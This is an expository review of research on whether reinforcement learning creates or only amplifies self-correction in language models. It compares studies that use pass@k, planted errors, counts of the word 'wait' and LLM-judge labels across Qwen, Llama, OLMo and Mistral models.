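A base model may be able to correct mistakes even if it seldom reconsiders them unprompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested this on 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and a solution with a deliberate error, added "Wait," and let the model continue. The problems covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers used flawed solutions that the models had written themselves.

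The six problem sets made 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. The models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. A single recovery is weak evidence of self-correction, since the largest set contained more than 9,000 planted errors. The trend over pretraining is more informative. Accuracy on planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

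The models made less progress with their own errors. The average correlation between pretraining and accuracy was only about 0.36, while the correlation between pretraining and how often the models explicitly pointed out a mistake was about 0.72. Pretraining seems to have improved their ability to notice errors more reliably than their ability to correct them. Early in pretraining, after 38 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model continued one flawed solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number."

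The researchers also varied the added words. With nothing added, the models still recovered more often as pretraining went on. With "Wait, I made a mistake", they did much better. "Wait," alone fell in between, and its results fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error after "Wait,", and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy without added words or any comment on the error. To use invented numbers, if $e$ is 40% and the two accuracies are 60% and 20%, the formula gives 36%. "Wait," helped when it led the model to acknowledge an error, and the model then did about as well as if the prompt had told it about the error.

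Planted errors are a better test of repair than of self-correction, because the model did not give the wrong answer itself and the added word hints at a problem. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* also counts every correct answer as a sign of reflection, even if the model ignored the flawed solution and started again. The test on the models' own errors is closer to a test of self-correction, but it includes only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly, so it can measure how often a model corrects its mistakes but not how often it abandons a right answer. Still, the study is good evidence that pretraining alone can give a model much of what it needs to repair a solution.

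### What pass@k measures

The dispute soon widened from self-correction to reasoning in general. If reward only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model should find the same solutions when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

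$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the true pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose it makes a model much better at 60 moderately hard problems but less likely to find rare solutions to 20 very hard ones:

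| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, 60 moderately hard problems | 15% | 70% |
| Success per attempt, 20 very hard problems | 2% | 0.1% |
| Success per attempt, 20 impossible problems | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1** | 9.4% | 42.0% |
| **Pass@256** | 79.9% | 64.5% |

With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves the moderately hard and very hard problems at least once. The trained model solves all the moderately hard ones but only about a fifth of the very hard ones.

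Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

| | Base model | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
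| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| New problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| New problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the fall in pass@256 means about 43 fewer problems solved. Yue and colleagues also compared other trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and the base models matched or overtook them as $k$ grew. In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

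A model can keep an ability even when its pass@256 falls. In the invented example, the trained model can still solve the very hard problems about once in 1,000 attempts. Part of the drop may come from less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of its base model, the trained model did slightly better at high $k$ but still fell behind the base model.

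They go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in the base models. Their main evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, based on the average log probability of its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions.

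Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity, being an average, can stay low even when the base model is very unlikely to take a decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution drops from near certainty to a probability of one in a million, the solution's perplexity rises by only about 1.4%. That token could be the "wait" that begins a necessary correction. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model finds most of the text likely, but not that it would ever write the whole solution.

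### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k gives credit for any correct final answer, however the model reached it. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers make base models look better than they are. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning ("chain of thought") are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning, using a smaller reasoning model to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024.

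Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, and checked some solutions by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest questions correctly at least once, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did. On hard AIME problems, they found sound solutions for five of the six problems they could judge from the base model, and for four of six from the trained one. These samples are small, but lucky guesses can't easily explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

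However, one of Yue and colleagues' examples of correct reasoning in a base model supports the objection. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Qwen2.5-7B calculates a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. It then reaches the false equation $900 = 1924$, identifies the error and tries a different approach. This gives the correct answer, 73, but only because two errors cancel out. The model adds $195 + 367 + 562 + 900$ and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it should have 905.

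The model in this example also revised its work without reinforcement learning. Both times, it worked out for itself that its earlier results were wrong and changed course, but it then needed luck to get the right answer. Yue and colleagues picked the response by hand after sampling 2,048 attempts at the hardest problems, so the example shows that a base model can revise in this way but not that it often does.

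Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why reward for the answer alone should favour sound reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such a response gets the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance for a response with flawed reasoning. In a large group of attempts with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO scores are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

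Suppose 20% of responses are sound, and these get the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed responses get it 10% of the time. Sound responses then score about $+1.46$ on average and flawed ones about $-0.36$, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This requires sound responses to be right more often than flawed ones, and the responses to include both right and wrong answers.

The theorem is consistent with the amplification view. If $p_c$ is zero, there are no sound responses to reinforce, so the theorem explains how good reasoning becomes more common, not where it comes from. Wen and colleagues' stronger evidence is their measurement at 1,024 attempts, but it depends on the judge, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that might be more likely to accept reasoning in the style of reward-trained models. The researchers did check the judge's reliability by hand.

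### How few words training changes

If training mainly selects among existing options, it should change few of a model's choices. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four pairs of base and trained Qwen models. Each base model wrote solutions by always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers recorded which token the trained model would have chosen at each point. The two models disagreed on only about 1% to 4% of tokens, mostly at points where the base model was uncertain. When they disagreed, the trained model usually chose the base model's second most likely token.

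In a further experiment, Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Because both models always chose their most likely token, this made the base model write the trained model's solution word for word, so its accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's. They present the match as evidence that these few choices cause the whole improvement, although the design guaranteed it. The control experiment is more useful. Replacing the tokens with random alternatives brought no improvement, so the specific choices at these points do matter.

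The paper's text states that the trained models never preferred a token from outside the base model's top five, but its table lists exceptions, ranging from 0.01% to 0.12% of tokens. At the highest rate, a 1,000-token solution would contain about one such token, and a single word can be enough to start a revision.

A solution can also be one that the base model would almost never write, even if each token in it is a likely choice. Suppose a solution depends on ten changed tokens, each of which has a 20% probability in the base model. The base model would make all ten choices about once in 10 million attempts, so the 256 attempts in pass@256 would almost certainly not include a correct answer, unless there are easier routes to it. A small number of changes therefore doesn't show whether the trained model has gained an ability.

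Akgül and colleagues' better evidence comes from a training method called ReasonMaxxer. They took 50 problems that a base model sometimes solved and sampled 20 attempts at each. In a single round of training, they made the tokens from correct attempts more likely and those from wrong attempts less likely, but only where the base model had been uncertain. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 29.8% to 50.2%. Conventional reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems had brought the same model to 49.6%, at an estimated cost of $200, compared with $4 for ReasonMaxxer. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the best conventionally trained version scored 73.2%, and the ReasonMaxxer version scored 70.6%.

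The researchers describe ReasonMaxxer as free of reinforcement learning, but it still scores attempts by whether they are correct and normalises the scores as GRPO does. It leaves out the repeated sampling from a changing model. Without the penalty on wrong attempts, accuracy reached only 39.8%. ReasonMaxxer's results are therefore good evidence that these gains don't need long exploration, but much weaker evidence that they don't need reward. They also support amplification, since a model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 of its own attempts.

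Karan and Du (2025), whom Akgül and colleagues cite, improve a base model's reasoning without changing its weights. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples step by step so that some outputs become more likely than others. Any improvement must therefore come from abilities the base model already had.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

The main counterargument is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, trained a model for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, the model showed new reasoning patterns after training but lost some ability as measured by pass@k. The ProRL team suggests that earlier results came from training on a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopping before the models had really begun to explore.

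Wen and colleagues also mention another team's model that beat its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. Guessing rarely works on such problems, so it is unlikely to explain the advantage. The result also means that the decline Yue and colleagues observed doesn't always follow from reward training. Most experiments in this dispute used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to much larger training runs.

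A more recent study, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reward can build on reasoning that comes from elsewhere. The researchers trained five models, some of which had already been fine-tuned. Ordinary reward training lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In a second version, the researchers found problems that each model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with reward, and repeated the cycle three times. This version beat the original models by 9.8 points.

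Cai and colleagues had asked the teacher for explicit self-reflection and several approaches to each problem, so the examples may have taught revision as well as mathematics. Their second version also selected its reward-training problems by difficulty, so the 9.8 points do not measure the effect of the teacher alone. But Yue and colleagues found a similar result without such selection. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, while a version trained by reward did not. At least in models of this size, examples from a stronger model seem to produce new solutions more reliably than ordinary reward training does.

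### What "already present" can mean

Both sides say that a behaviour was or wasn't "already present" in the base model, but the phrase can mean four different things:

- **Possible:** the model can do it under favourable conditions, such as a helpful prompt or a hand-picked response out of thousands.
- **Sampled now and then:** it turns up in ordinary responses, but only in a minority of them.
- **Frequent:** the model does it in a large share of the responses where it would be relevant.
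- **Frequent and effective:** the model does it often, and gets more answers right as a result.

| Study | What it found before reward | Sense it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Some reflective words, but hardly any use of "wait" | Sampled now and then, for the words |
| Liu and colleagues | Reflective passages in ordinary responses | Sampled now and then, for reflection |
| *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* | Recovery from planted errors and from some of the models' own | Possible, for repair |
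| Yue and colleagues | Correct answers within hundreds of attempts, and a hand-picked response that revised itself | Sampled now and then, for answers; possible, for revision |
| Wen and colleagues | Sound reasoning, but less of it than after training | Sampled now and then, for sound reasoning |
| Akgül and colleagues | The trained model's word choices among the base model's likely options | Possible, for whole solutions |
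| Cai and colleagues | Some problems still unsolved after 256 attempts | None, for solutions to those problems |

Evidence from R1-Zero's base model makes it unlikely that reward training created reflection from nothing. DeepSeek's word counts and Liu and colleagues' comparison both indicate that the training made reflection more frequent, although longer responses may explain part of the increase.

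None of these studies shows that a base model's revisions were frequent and effective. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often unprompted revisions fix wrong answers and how often they break correct ones, both in the base model and at several points during training. If the base model's revisions broke as many answers as they fixed, and the trained model's fixed more than they broke, then reinforcement learning would have produced self-correction from a habit of reconsidering that the model learned in pretraining.

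## What happens when the starting model is changed

If reward mainly strengthens habits that a base model already has, the same training should affect different base models differently. Researchers have tested this by giving several models the same reward training, and by adding habits to a model before that training begins. These comparisons are most useful when the researchers also measured how often each model revised its work beforehand.

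### Qwen and Llama play Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate, and it checked its results and backtracked more. Llama did little checking or backtracking throughout training.

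The models differed before training. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label responses for backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four behaviors substantially more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama, but it still seldom backtracked. These starting rates fit the results, but two models are a small sample, and Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways that could affect how well they learn.

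Qwen's later behaviour also shows that counting written revisions can mislead. At first it commented on its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. A labeller looking for explicit checks would record a decline, even though the model was still moving on from wrong attempts.

### Adding the habits before the reward

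To test whether the habits themselves mattered, Gandhi and colleagues changed the models and kept the reward training the same. They first fine-tuned each model on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger language model, to show particular habits. One set of solutions showed only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other habit, and one showed all four habits. After this fine-tuning, both models improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and Llama matched or beat the original Qwen.

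Two control sets replaced the reasoning with either nothing or placeholder tokens, with as many placeholders as there were tokens in the solutions with all four habits. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both, so practice with the task's format and room for a longer answer were not enough to improve it. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had shown before. The reward that had strengthened those habits in the original Qwen did not restore them.

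Most surprisingly, Llama did as well after priming on solutions that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers as it did after priming on correct solutions. It therefore needed a way of searching rather than successful answers from Claude to copy. Reward could then favour the searches that succeeded.

In the model primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards less common. This fits the optimisation-pressure explanation, because training kept the habits that helped. But training could select among these habits only because the researchers had included them in the priming examples.

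Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model needs such habits to make good use of longer reasoning, but their experiments support a slightly weaker claim. Every set of examples that demonstrated habits included backtracking, so the results don't show whether verification alone would have been enough. Longer training might also have reinforced a habit that the unprimed Llama used very rarely.

Priming on Countdown solutions is an artificial way to give a model a habit, so the researchers also changed the pretraining data. They continued Llama's pretraining on material from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, selected so that more of it showed these habits. With the same reward training, Llama then improved as Qwen had. The habits can therefore come from general mathematical text, which makes it more plausible that Qwen also acquired them in pretraining.

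### One recipe, ten base models

Zeng and colleagues applied one zero-RL recipe to ten base models, with the same training settings for each. Each model trained on about 8,000 school and competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers matched the problems' difficulty to each model and gave some weaker models simpler prompts. They used GPT-4o to label the models' habits on a separate set of olympiad problems over the course of training.

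| Base model | Average score before and after | Habits at the start | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Almost no verification or backtracking | Rose to about half of responses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Little verification | Verification rose about three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Little verification | Verification rose about three- to fourfold |
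| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Frequent | Little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Frequent | Little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare | No noticeable growth |

The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The two Qwen models in the table gained about 15 points with little change in these habits, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to correct itself. Mistral-7B also became more accurate, but the habits stayed rare. This is a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim that reinforcement learning produces self-correction in any architecture, although Mistral-7B was so weak that it may have produced few useful revisions for training to reinforce.

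Mistral-Small-24B is the strongest evidence here that optimisation pressure produces self-correction. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging from scratch. In one example, the trained model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails a condition, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. The base model does not check its solution to the same problem.

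Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that appears in only 1% of the base model's responses, because even that rate can provide enough examples to reward. To tell whether training created a habit or strengthened a rare one, researchers would need to sample the base model many more times and report the count.

Results from the same model also complicate the claim that reward only makes existing solutions more likely. On two competition tests, its pass@k after training stayed 13 to 30 points above the base model's for every $k$ up to 128. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models caught up with their trained versions as the number of attempts grew. The results may differ because Mistral started with fewer of these habits than Qwen, so training had more to add. Nobody has tested this by giving Mistral the habits first and measuring pass@k again.

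Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can make the final model worse. When Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on conventional worked solutions, its accuracy rose quickly, but it explored less during reinforcement learning and ended up worse than without the fine-tuning. Its advanced reasoning habits also developed less. Conventional solutions usually go straight to the answer, so they may have taught the model not to reconsider its steps. This is consistent with the Countdown results, where wrong solutions that showed the right habits prepared a model as well as correct ones did.

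### The same models in Korean

A starting model can also be better at correcting errors in one language than in another. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 68% of flawed solutions in English but only 35% in Korean. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 73% and 39%. The researchers measured these rates before doing any reward training, and their prompts told the models to correct the solutions.

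The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on Korean problems. For each model and test, they took 100 problems the model had got wrong, showed the trained model its wrong solutions and counted how many it corrected. Separately, they tuned the models before the reward training by adjusting 100 early-layer neurons from among those that mattered most for processing Korean. The tuning examples were solutions containing self-corrections, which began in English, moved to a mixture of English and Korean, and ended in Korean.

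| Model | Korean test | Corrected after reward alone | Corrected after tuning and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 29% | 68% |

Reward alone also raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.7 to 8.7 after tuning. Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a model that can already reason in the language. The neurons they chose seem to matter for that ability. Switching off 100 of them in Llama's early layers reduced its success at correcting flawed Korean solutions from 35% to 9%, while switching off 100 random neurons had almost no effect.

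The cause of the large gains in the table is harder to identify. The tuning examples demonstrated self-correction, so they taught the models the behaviour being tested as well as better use of Korean. The main results also don't include scores on this test for models that had been tuned but not yet trained with reward. On the other test, tuning alone raised Llama's success at correcting Korean solutions from 35% to 43% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 39% to 55%. Reward may have added much of the rest, but the two tests use different errors and prompts, so subtracting one result from the other would be misleading.

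Every solution in the 100-problem test was wrong, so the test also shows how often a model fixes wrong solutions but can't show how often it breaks correct ones. Qwen3-8B's 4% on GSM8K remains unexplained. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model solves most of those problems without needing to correct anything, but they had deliberately chosen problems it got wrong.

### Where "wait" comes from

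A word is easier to trace than a habit because researchers can count it without interpreting the text. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often language models wrote "wait" at different stages of training. They treated the word as nearly absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000. The table groups the finished models by how their developers trained them.

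| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

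The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Formatting probably accounts for part of that gain, because the base model scored poorly with the prompt the researchers used for it. Still, the result holds across many runs, so a model doesn't need to write "wait" to make large gains.

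The count depends slightly on which runs qualify. Kou and colleagues included a released model only if it reached at least half its published accuracy in their tests and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. They added this rule after seeing poor results from some models, which could introduce bias. Without the rule, though, the word stayed nearly absent in 22 of 23 runs.

The one exception is a model from the General-Reasoner project, which applied zero-RL to Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Most uses began a sentence that corrected something, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." RL seems to have reinforced a word that the base model very rarely wrote. At the base model's rate, a training run that generated a billion tokens would contain about 2,300 instances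 of it.

Neither the base model nor the recipe explains the exception by itself. The same recipe left the larger Qwen3-14B using the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own recipe, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 and then fell to 0.03. They suspect that the smaller base model had a latent tendency to use the word, because its pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces.

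OLMo-3's history is clearer because its developers released copies of the model from each training stage. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. After mid-training, which included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times higher. It reached 4.94 in the finished base model, before any reinforcement learning. The timing strongly suggests that the mid-training data caused the increase, although Kou and colleagues did not confirm this by repeating the training without the traces.

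Some newer base models also write "wait" before any reward training. MiMo-7B-Base uses it 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and the four Qwen3.5 base models tested use it between 0.93 and 1.96 times. If a developer applies zero-RL to one of these models and later finds "wait" throughout its traces, the developer can't tell from the word's presence alone what the reward training produced.

### Reward can multiply the word or remove it

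If a model already writes "wait", the effect of reward on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. When OLMo-3's developers trained its base model with zero-RL, the word became about two and a half times as common. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, without the penalty that some recipes impose for moving away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the word was slightly less common than before. When they added a small penalty of this kind, the result was too uncertain to show whether the word became more or less common.

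| Starting model | Reward training | Rate of "wait" after training, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Released zero-RL recipe, at step 400 | 1.58 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Released zero-RL recipe, final model | About 2.5 |
| MiMo-7B | Released zero-RL recipe | About 1.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Kou and colleagues' GRPO, at step 400 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the word planted | Kou and colleagues' GRPO, at step 400 | 0 |

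A model may write "wait" more often while each use contributes less to its reasoning. Kou and colleagues compared three correct solutions to one problem from different stages of OLMo-3's zero-RL training. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times, an intermediate version 16 times and the final version 36 times. In the base model's solution, the word introduced questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" In the final version's solution, it also introduced restatements of values that were already right, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

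The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use the word "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with the word. The model then used it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that training with reward would make the word even more common, but after 400 steps it did not appear once in about 3.1 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same training.

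Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training could have removed the word by favouring shorter responses. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished. The word still fell from 7.45 uses per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 0.01. They conclude that the training penalised the word itself. This may be true of their recipe, but a neutral opener, "Next," fell to 12% of its planted rate in a similar run, so the training probably removed some of the planted style along with the word.

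Llama kept the backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues had planted when it was later trained with reward, but Qwen2.5-Math lost its planted word, probably because the researchers had planted different kinds of habit. Llama learned a way of searching for an answer to Countdown, which often takes several tries. Qwen2.5-Math learned to start sentences with a particular word in solutions that were already correct, and it could solve many of the problems without that word. A habit should survive reward training if it raises the chance of a correct answer, but may not if it only adds words. However, the two experiments also used different models, tasks and algorithms, and nobody has planted both kinds of habit in the same model.

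### A word is not the behaviour

Kou and colleagues state that they measured use of the word "wait", and that a model can reflect without writing it. Qwen2.5 models, for example, hardly ever write "wait", yet Gandhi and colleagues found frequent verification and backtracking in the 3-billion-parameter version before any reward training. The near absence of the word in 17 zero-RL runs therefore doesn't show that those models failed to revise their work, or that reward training didn't make them revise more.

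The gap is widest for Mistral-Small-24B. According to GPT-4o's labels, reward training raised verification and backtracking from almost nothing to about half of the model's responses. When Kou and colleagues tested the same trained model on different problems, they found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer. Either the model learned to revise in other words, or GPT-4o labelled too many responses as revisions. The published example, in which the model wrote "let's try another possibility", supports the first explanation for at least one response.

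### When the judge is a language model

Most evidence about habits in this field depends on a language model to read and label traces. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against people, using 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the base model and some from late in its zero-RL training. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on whether each sentence revised something, without knowing which model had written it. They then weighted the sentences to estimate how common revisions were at each stage.

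| Labeller | Sentences that revise, base model | Sentences that revise, after zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Based on Qwen2.5-7B's labels, training halved the share of sentences that revised something, but based on people's labels, it increased that share about twelvefold. Qwen2.5-7B still scored fairly well on kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Its kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b.

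A judge can agree with people on most sentences and still get the trend wrong if its mistakes are concentrated at one stage. The human labels imply 13 revisions per 1,000 sentences from the base model, but the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, counted 260, so at least 247 were false alarms. After training, it counted 129 where people found 159, a much smaller error in the opposite direction. Researchers measuring a change over training therefore have to check the judge separately on traces from before and after.

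Kou and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, the models used as judges in the Mistral and Countdown experiments. Those models may be more reliable than Qwen2.5-7B, as gpt-oss-20b was in Kou and colleagues' tests. The Countdown results depend less on the judges' labels, because priming changed the models' scores as well as their apparent habits. The claim that Mistral started with almost no reflection depends much more on those labels.

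The human labels are also some of the most direct evidence that reward can increase revision itself, not just the words associated with it. They come from a model that had already learned to write "wait" in mid-training, which is consistent with reward amplifying an existing behavior. But the sample is small, so the plausible range for the later figure is wide (4.4% to 36.0%), and the labels don't show whether the revisions corrected errors.

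### Reports that self-correction emerged

Some researchers report that reinforcement learning produced revision in models that had not shown it before. In work by Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, the starting point was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. With a reward for correct answers alone, its responses did not grow longer and the researchers saw no backtracking or verification. They then added a reward for length:

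$$R = 0.8 \times [\text{answer is correct}] - 0.2\,\frac{C}{|o|}$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $C$ is a positive constant. A longer response makes the second term less negative, whether or not its answer is right. The training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. This penalty adds up over the tokens of a response, which favours shorter responses, and the length reward partly offsets that effect.

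With this reward, the model produced some convincing revisions. In a geometry problem about a rectangle, it derived $x^2 = 0$, then flagged the error itself because the rectangle would have no area. It rechecked its earlier steps, found two conflicting expressions for the same length and eventually reached the right answer, 141.

The evidence that this behaviour was new is much weaker. Ye and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if the model doesn't show it in ordinary step-by-step answers, but they don't report how often the original model revised its work. They rely on selected examples and on response length, which can grow without any revision. They also accept that backtracking and self-correction are implicitly present in pretraining data, though less common than straightforward reasoning.

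Even if the behaviour was new, a reward for correct answers was not enough to produce it in this model. The researchers also had to reward longer responses. With a reward for correct answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct developed longer responses and signs of search in mathematics, but not in programming. The result therefore depended on both the model and the task.

Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, saw verification increase in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B without rewarding length. Instruction tuning may explain the difference, since they also found that conventional fine-tuning suppressed these behaviors during later reward training. But the two groups used different algorithms and measures. Training the base and instruction-tuned versions with the same algorithm and measures would test this directly.

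The main accuracy result in the paper by Ye and colleagues is also poor evidence of emergence. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces raised Llama's score on 500 MATH problems from 50.6% to 70.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.4%.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, which applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. The reward covered correct answers and format, and the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after the first stage of training. Tang and colleagues report that it spontaneously learned to verify its work and to try several approaches to a problem. A version with 104 billion parameters needed an additional, hand-designed reward to verify its work. They conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary.

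Their evidence for self-verification is a single trace. The model calculates the volume of liquid in a tank, compares the result with a known formula, writes "Wait" and rechecks an earlier calculation. Every check confirms the answer, so the example shows verification but no self-correction. Kou and colleagues point out that the report also omits how often the base model wrote words like "Wait".

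Without starting rates for both models, the difference between the two sizes has at least two possible explanations. Reward may create habits more effectively in a larger model, or the larger model may have learned more of them in pretraining. The Countdown study gives some support to the second, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of the habits than the small one before any reward training.

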